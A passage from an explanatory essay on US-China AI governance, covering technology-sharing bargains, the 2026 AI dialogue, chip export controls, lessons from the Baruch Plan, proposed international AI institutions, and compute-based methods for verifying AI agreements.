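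This looks like the Goldilocks effect. The objectors were close enough to building a bomb for the superpowers to make concessions, but most were far enough away to find help with nuclear energy attractive. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the bargain. Alliances and security guarantees also gave many countries a reason to do without a bomb. Dane Swango, whose work Stafford and Trager discuss, denies that the treaty was a trade. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping the states that signed and was willing to help some that did not sign. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was essential to winning over the other countries, whatever Washington intended. Their reply seems reasonable, since Swango himself wrote that those countries demanded something in return for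 joining.

A more serious objection is that civilian help can spread weapons technology. Stafford and Trager cite three studies suggesting that states receiving nuclear assistance are more likely to seek or acquire a bomb. One of them, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that states that join the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme. Both findings could be true, since assistance makes a bomb easier to build and treaty members have more to lose by pursuing one. But the states most willing to join may have been those that never wanted a bomb. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most suppliers began to require non-proliferation commitments in exchange for help, which brought practice closer to the bargain in the model.

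The main weakness of the parallel for the United States and China is that the two superpowers behind the deal offered it to less powerful states, not to each other. Many of those states relied on one of the superpowers for protection, and Stafford and Trager acknowledged that small allies will accept risks that a major power would refuse.

### Can anyone separate safe AI from dangerous AI?

In the handbook chapter, Dafoe summarised a comparison of AI and nuclear weapons that he had made with Waqar Zaidi. They thought that dangerous uses of AI would be harder to separate from beneficial ones. AI expertise is also more widely spread, and AI's risks are harder to understand. Other countries can detect a nuclear test, but not the deployment of a cyber-weapon. Nuclear programmes also depend on fuel and centrifuges, which governments can control. The nearest equivalent for AI is computer hardware,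 but it has many ordinary uses.

The bargain can work even though safe and dangerous AI overlap. In the model, each discovery builds on the last, so everything the leader shares also brings the laggard closer to the breakthrough. The laggard therefore remains a threat, which is why the leader keeps sharing. The deal separates using AI from doing research on it, and doesn't need a line between civilian and military knowledge.

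That line could be just as hard to maintain. A capable AI system can help with AI research, so a country might use the technology it received to do the research it had promised to give up. The bargain is also worth less to a laggard that can get similar technology from published models or companies in other countries.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the aim would be to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. The two countries had last held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes that meeting as a mismatch,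 because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. By July 2026, China wanted technical talks instead of political ones, according to Quartz (2026).

The United States and China first discussed AI in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the purpose of the talks is to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"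 dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Expectations for November varied even within the US government. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical conversations but there was nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). A week later, it was still not publicly known who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

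Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The clearest result of that month is a spoken commitment that only the American side has described. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying after the meeting that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), includes Xi's call to guard against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but no military agreement. Neither account mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month.

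### The six conjectures in 2026

On Dafoe's ladder, the commitment on military decisions is a norm, and the incident channel is a modest agreement. His conjectures suggest that cooperation would start with steps like these. A country loses little by warning the other about an accident, and neither gains a decisive advantage by ignoring the channel.

Both governments now talk about shared dangers, so the mutual interest Dafoe hoped for is more visible than it was in 2018. But he also thought rivals would cooperate only if they saw little to gain from acting alone, and Bessent still calls America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

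Trust is harder to judge. The leaders have met three times this year and plan to meet again in December. Yet Dafoe's hopeful view of relations between China and the West was out of date by 2022, when he described the two sides separating their supply chains and research. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition. The incident channel gives that view some support, though it has yet to handle a known incident.

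The rule about military decisions is simple and appealing, which should help the two sides agree on terms. But Bessent described it both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only major operations, which would be a much narrower promise. It would also be hard for outsiders to check whether a person had made a decision or just approved what a machine proposed.

Breakout time has probably become shorter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a country that secretly kept developing AI for six months after its rival stopped could have models that handle tasks three times as long. Although METR's tasks are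 mostly in software, and completing longer tasks doesn't automatically bring military dominance, faster progress leaves less time to catch a cheat.

A technology-sharing bargain could also weaken if the laggard's leaders believe that the breakthrough is close. The laggard accepts the deal partly because it expects many rounds of shared discoveries, so its leaders have less to lose by breaking the deal when they expect fewer rounds.

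### Chips as something to trade

Stafford and Trager count a decision not to restrict exports as a form of technology sharing. The United States has instead tightened its restrictions with a new rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

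In the model, a wider gap can make the leader less willing to bargain and still not make the laggard give up. Asia Times (2026) reported a similar prediction from Chinese commentators, that more controls will push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent has noticed few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, and put this down to China's efforts to build its own chips. He also thought China was probably many years behind.

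But chip controls also give Washington something to offer, so they could be the start of a bargain. Washington could relax them in return for Chinese restraint and tighten them again if China cheated. There is little sign of such a trade so far. Bessent presented the military commitment as separate from the competition over AI, and Brookings lists the link between the talks and chip controls among the issues still to settle. Relaxing the controls will also be worth less to China as its own chips improve.

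### Should the talks seek limits on capabilities?

The case for limits is that warnings and shared testing methods leave each side as eager to win as before, and even a technology-sharing deal lets the leader continue towards the breakthrough. Stafford and Trager wrote that such a deal may not go far enough for the most dangerous technologies, and that humanity might be better off with a total ban on research in some areas.

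They also cautioned that some technologies benefit other countries so much that an agreement to slow progress could leave the world worse off. Trump's objection is about power. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

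Limits would also be harder to agree on than anything the two governments have tried. The governments would need a shared measure of capability, a way to detect violations before breakout, and a reason for the side that is ahead to stop. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri proposes the smaller step of discussing what developers must do before they release a system. That would let both countries keep improving their models, but it would not address dangerous systems that a government or company uses only internally.

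## International institutions and the verification of AI agreements

An agreement that does not rely on trust alone needs someone to check compliance and a way to do so. In the 2018 agenda, Dafoe described four kinds of international body that could help, each more powerful than the last.

The weakest kind of institution, a safety agency, would only set standards. Dafoe thought this feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, because states can't tell whether a rival is complying until they agree on what compliance means. An inspectorate, like the WTO or the IAEA, would also check what states do and rule on violations. It could authorise other states to impose sanctions. An enforcer would have enough power of its own to make states comply. The strongest, a development authority, would control the dangerous technology itself. For AI, that would mean a global development programme with a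 monopoly on the strategic technology, "sufficiently outside the control of the great powers".

A stronger international body depends less on its members' goodwill but gives them more reason to fear it. If it could force the United States or China to shut down a data centre, it would be something like a great power. Dafoe asked whether such states would ever give up that much control, and how to stop a world body from becoming totalitarian. He suggested looking at the one serious attempt to create a development authority, the American plan of 1946 for atomic energy.

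### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Dafoe later studied that attempt with the historian Waqar Zaidi in a GovAI working paper, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). They recount that the State Department asked a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to design a system of international control. The consultants thought inspections alone would not be enough. In March 1946 they proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, should own all the world's uranium mines and refineries and carry out every activity with a military use. It would spread its plants across many countries, so that no single state could seize them all if the system collapsed.

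Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan at the UN, made it tougher. He wanted to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters and to punish violators, possibly with an atomic attack. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until later. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch was asking Moscow to give up both before Washington decided whether to go ahead.

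The Soviet counterproposal had the opposite bias. It would have required all states to destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty coming into force, and each country would have punished violations under its own laws. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

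Zaidi and Dafoe doubted that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Any staged process favours one side at each stage, and inspections thorough enough to reassure the American government would have looked to the Soviet government like a threat to its survival. Neither government wanted a deal very much. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and many American officials thought the United States needed its bomb to defend Europe and would keep its monopoly for years.

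The United States and China would face the same problem of who goes first. A development authority for AI would require the leader to hand over its advantage and the laggard to open its laboratories, and whoever moved first would be exposed if the other backed out. A further difficulty is that private companies own most AI technology, whereas governments owned nuclear technology in 1946.

Still, this is a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warned against reading too much into the outcome. They were also struck that such a radical idea became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. A devastating war and a weapon whose effects everyone could see had helped it get that far. An AI disaster might make governments similarly willing to consider ideas that now seem unrealistic, but it might also convince them that they need to control the technology themselves.

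*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in 2024, reports no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This is a broader reason for doubt. If the finding is right, the obstacle in 1946 was not specific to Stalin or Baruch.

### Two proposals from 2023

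In 2023, Dafoe and several of his former colleagues worked on proposals that asked less of the great powers. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggested four organisations with different jobs. Trager was the only one of the eleven authors then at GovAI. The four organisations were:

- **A Commission on Frontier AI**, which would assess the evidence on benefits and risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. That panel's recent assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and research on the risks of advanced AI was much thinner.
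- **An Advanced AI Governance Organization**, which would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. It combines the agenda's safety agency with some of the powers of an inspectorate. International standards usually take a long time to agree, while AI changes quickly.
- **A Frontier AI Collaborative**, which would develop or buy advanced AI and give more countries access to it. It could offer access as a reward for accepting safety rules, but it might also spread dangerous technology.
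- **An AI Safety Project**, which would give leading researchers the computing power and access to models that they need for safety work. Companies might refuse access, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories building the models.

Ho and colleagues expected monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, but thought it might be possible if the major powers came to see the safety of advanced AI as a shared interest.

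A month later, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to get countries to follow AI standards without giving a world body the power to enforce them. An International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would need to adopt the international standards in its own law and show that it could enforce them. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries advanced chips. Trager and Lennart Heim were then at GovAI, which published a summary of the plan. Most of the other authors worked at universities or Microsoft.

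The model came from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. If a country falls short of international aviation standards, for example, American regulators can ban its airlines from flying to the United States. China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if they meet the same standards. Trager and colleagues suggested that certified countries should eventually have to enforce the trade restrictions too. A country that kept trading with a violator would then risk losing its own certificate, so governments would have to cooperate to avoid punishing a violator, whereas normally they have to cooperate to punish one.

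National regulators would inspect the companies, so international officials would see fewer trade secrets. This matters because some countries seem to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. But it means trusting each government to police its own companies, which is hardest when the government wants them to win a race.

The plan leaves out military AI. Trager and colleagues expected serious risks to appear first in civilian systems and thought arms control would take longer. This exclusion makes the plan easier to accept but less useful against a race between armed forces. Import bans would put more pressure on small exporters than on the United States or China, which have huge domestic markets.

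Governments have since created bodies similar to some on Ho and colleagues' list. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, which resembles the proposed commission. Several countries have founded AI safety institutes, but these are national bodies, not a joint project. The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues proposed does not exist. They assumed that the leading AI states would soon license or closely regulate developers at home and could then align their rules, but Trump has opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

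In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain, according to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). As in the certification plan, a group of countries coordinates over AI supply chains, but the declaration protects technology from outsiders, while Trager and colleagues wanted to use trade to bring outsiders under common safety rules.

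### Why inspectors would count chips

An inspectorate needs something to inspect. Building an advanced AI system takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or compute. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explained in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) why compute is the easiest of these to govern. GovAI staff wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Cambridge and elsewhere. They gave four reasons:

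- Compute is **detectable**, because large training runs need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity.
- It is **excludable**. A government can stop a shipment of chips, but it can't easily take back an algorithm once someone has published it.
- It is **quantifiable**, since inspectors can count chips and work out how much they can do.
- Its **supply chain is concentrated**. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them.

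A rough calculation shows the scale. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the size at which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report them. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so:

4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.46 × 10²¹ operations per chip

10²⁶ ÷ (3.46 × 10²¹) ≈ 29,000 chips

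A country would therefore need about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. With 5,000 chips, the same run would take about 19 months, which gives inspectors much more time to notice it.

The limit would lose its value unless governments kept lowering it. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If the number of chips fell at the same rate, a run that needs 29,000 chips today would need about 2,900 in two years. Inspectors would have to watch many more data centres, and more of them would be doing ordinary work.

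### Checking a data centre without stealing its secrets

Counting chips does not show what they are used for. Inspectors could find out by examining the code and the models, but that would involve the tradeoff between transparency and security, which much of the research on verification tries to avoid.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines several possible agreements and how states could verify them. Its 27 authors, from a range of institutions, made pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics so that their conclusions would not depend on a breakthrough or on friendly relations. They concluded that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, and some with existing hardware. Verifying rules on how data centres develop and run AI would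 need new equipment, but could become possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

In one of their schemes, countries would install devices in their data centres that only perform verification, which should make the devices easier for both sides to examine for hidden functions. The countries would also build a data centre that both sides had checked, where computers could analyse secret information without revealing it.

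Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a use for such a shared data centre in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report they wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. A country would keep a register of the work its chips had done, and the data centre would repeat some of it. If the results matched, inspectors could have more confidence in the register without seeing the model or the code.

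Inspectors could leave some chip time unchecked, as long as it was too short for a banned training run. If a country had 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example, a banned run would use about 29% of their time over 100 days, so inspectors would have to account for at least 71%. If the country could spread the run over a year, it would need only about 8% of the chips' time, and inspectors would have to account for 92%. So the longer the period an agreement covers, the more complete the checks have to be.

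Harack and colleagues were much less hopeful about AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where they expected detailed rules to face severe political obstacles. Unlike data centres, drones move, and a government would have to let a rival examine weapons it might use against them. The promise Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, to keep humans involved in military decisions, falls largely into this harder category.

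### What is ready and what it would cost

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six "layers" of verification. One relies on security features inside AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure things like their power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance largely by itself, so a country that defeated one would still have to get past the others. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to leave smaller users alone.

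They and Scher and Thiergart broadly agree on what governments could do now and what needs more work:

| Method | Readiness | Main cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Available now | Countries must let foreign inspectors into their data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Available now | Nobody knows how well they would work if staff are loyal or lie well |
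| Devices attached to existing chips | Scher and Thiergart thought one version could take under two years to design and test; Baker and colleagues still saw unsolved problems | Both sides must trust the devices, and someone must make and install them |
| A shared data centre that repeats some of the work | Needs years of preparation | Both sides must trust the site with sensitive information |
| Security features inside chips | Basic versions are common, but not secure enough to stop a determined state | Countries may have to replace insecure chips |

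The two papers differ mainly in emphasis. Scher and Thiergart argued that access can often make up for missing technology, so a government that needed an agreement soon could accept more inspections. Baker and colleagues put more weight on developing tools that protect secrets. Access costs little money but uses up a lot of political goodwill, while better tools are expensive but easier for governments to accept. Governments that wait for a crisis before funding the tools may therefore have only intrusive methods available.

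These studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because their authors overlap. Scher also worked on the Oxford Martin study, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both that study and the RAND paper. Baker and colleagues relied partly on interviews with 18 experts, and much of the equipment they discussed does not exist yet. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* is more sceptical, arguing that some problems in verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution.

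### What inspections might miss

Even perfect checks of known data centres would not reveal an undeclared one. Scher and Thiergart recommended tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips. Tracking becomes harder as China builds its own chip industry, since inspectors would then need access to Chinese factories as well as foreign suppliers' records. Intelligence agencies could fill some gaps, but a government may be unable to publish what it knows without revealing how it found out.

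Baker and colleagues warned that verification could also leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. They suggested, for instance, that if a device could also shut chips down, several parties should have to approve its use. Otherwise one party could shut down chips in a country that had accepted the device for inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a treaty body and a domestic regulator need substantially different things from such hardware. A regulator can fine a company that tampers with a device, while a treaty body may be dealing with the government that ordered the tampering.

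A limit on training may also miss much of what makes AI powerful, because many trained models now get better results when they use more compute on each problem. Researchers call this **inference scaling**, and GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) examines its consequences for policy. A country could obey a limit on training and still gain an advantage by running its models for longer or running more copies.

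Monitoring how a model is used is harder than looking for one large training run. Scher and Thiergart pointed out that inspectors would need to know about every copy of the model. They suggested security strong enough to keep the model inside a known data centre, which the inspectors could then watch closely. That might work for a government's most powerful systems, but it would not help with models that developers have already published.

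### The first trials

Engineers have started to build some of this. In August 2026, Tom Milton wrote in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that his company, Amodo, was building a pilot in Sheffield to verify what AI chips do when models are in use. He estimated that the world had spent less than £15 million on technical verification research for international agreements, and that only about 15 engineers worked on it full time. Milton was asking the British government to support his field, so he had an interest in making it look promising and neglected. But if his estimates are roughly right, the Oxford Martin study's timetable of "a few years" assumes far more effort than anyone was making that summer.

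Demand for verification tools has grown faster than the work on them. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Milton wanted Britain's AI Security Institute to start its own verification team and to test the Sheffield pilot by trying to disguise training as ordinary use. He noted that a paper from such a collaboration would be the first public paper on these schemes with any government partner.

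He also called for international experiments in 2027, citing the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests. The experiment let both governments test the methods before relying on them in a treaty. An AI version could use a data centre with no valuable secrets, so that the United States and China could test the equipment before either had to trust it with its most advanced models.
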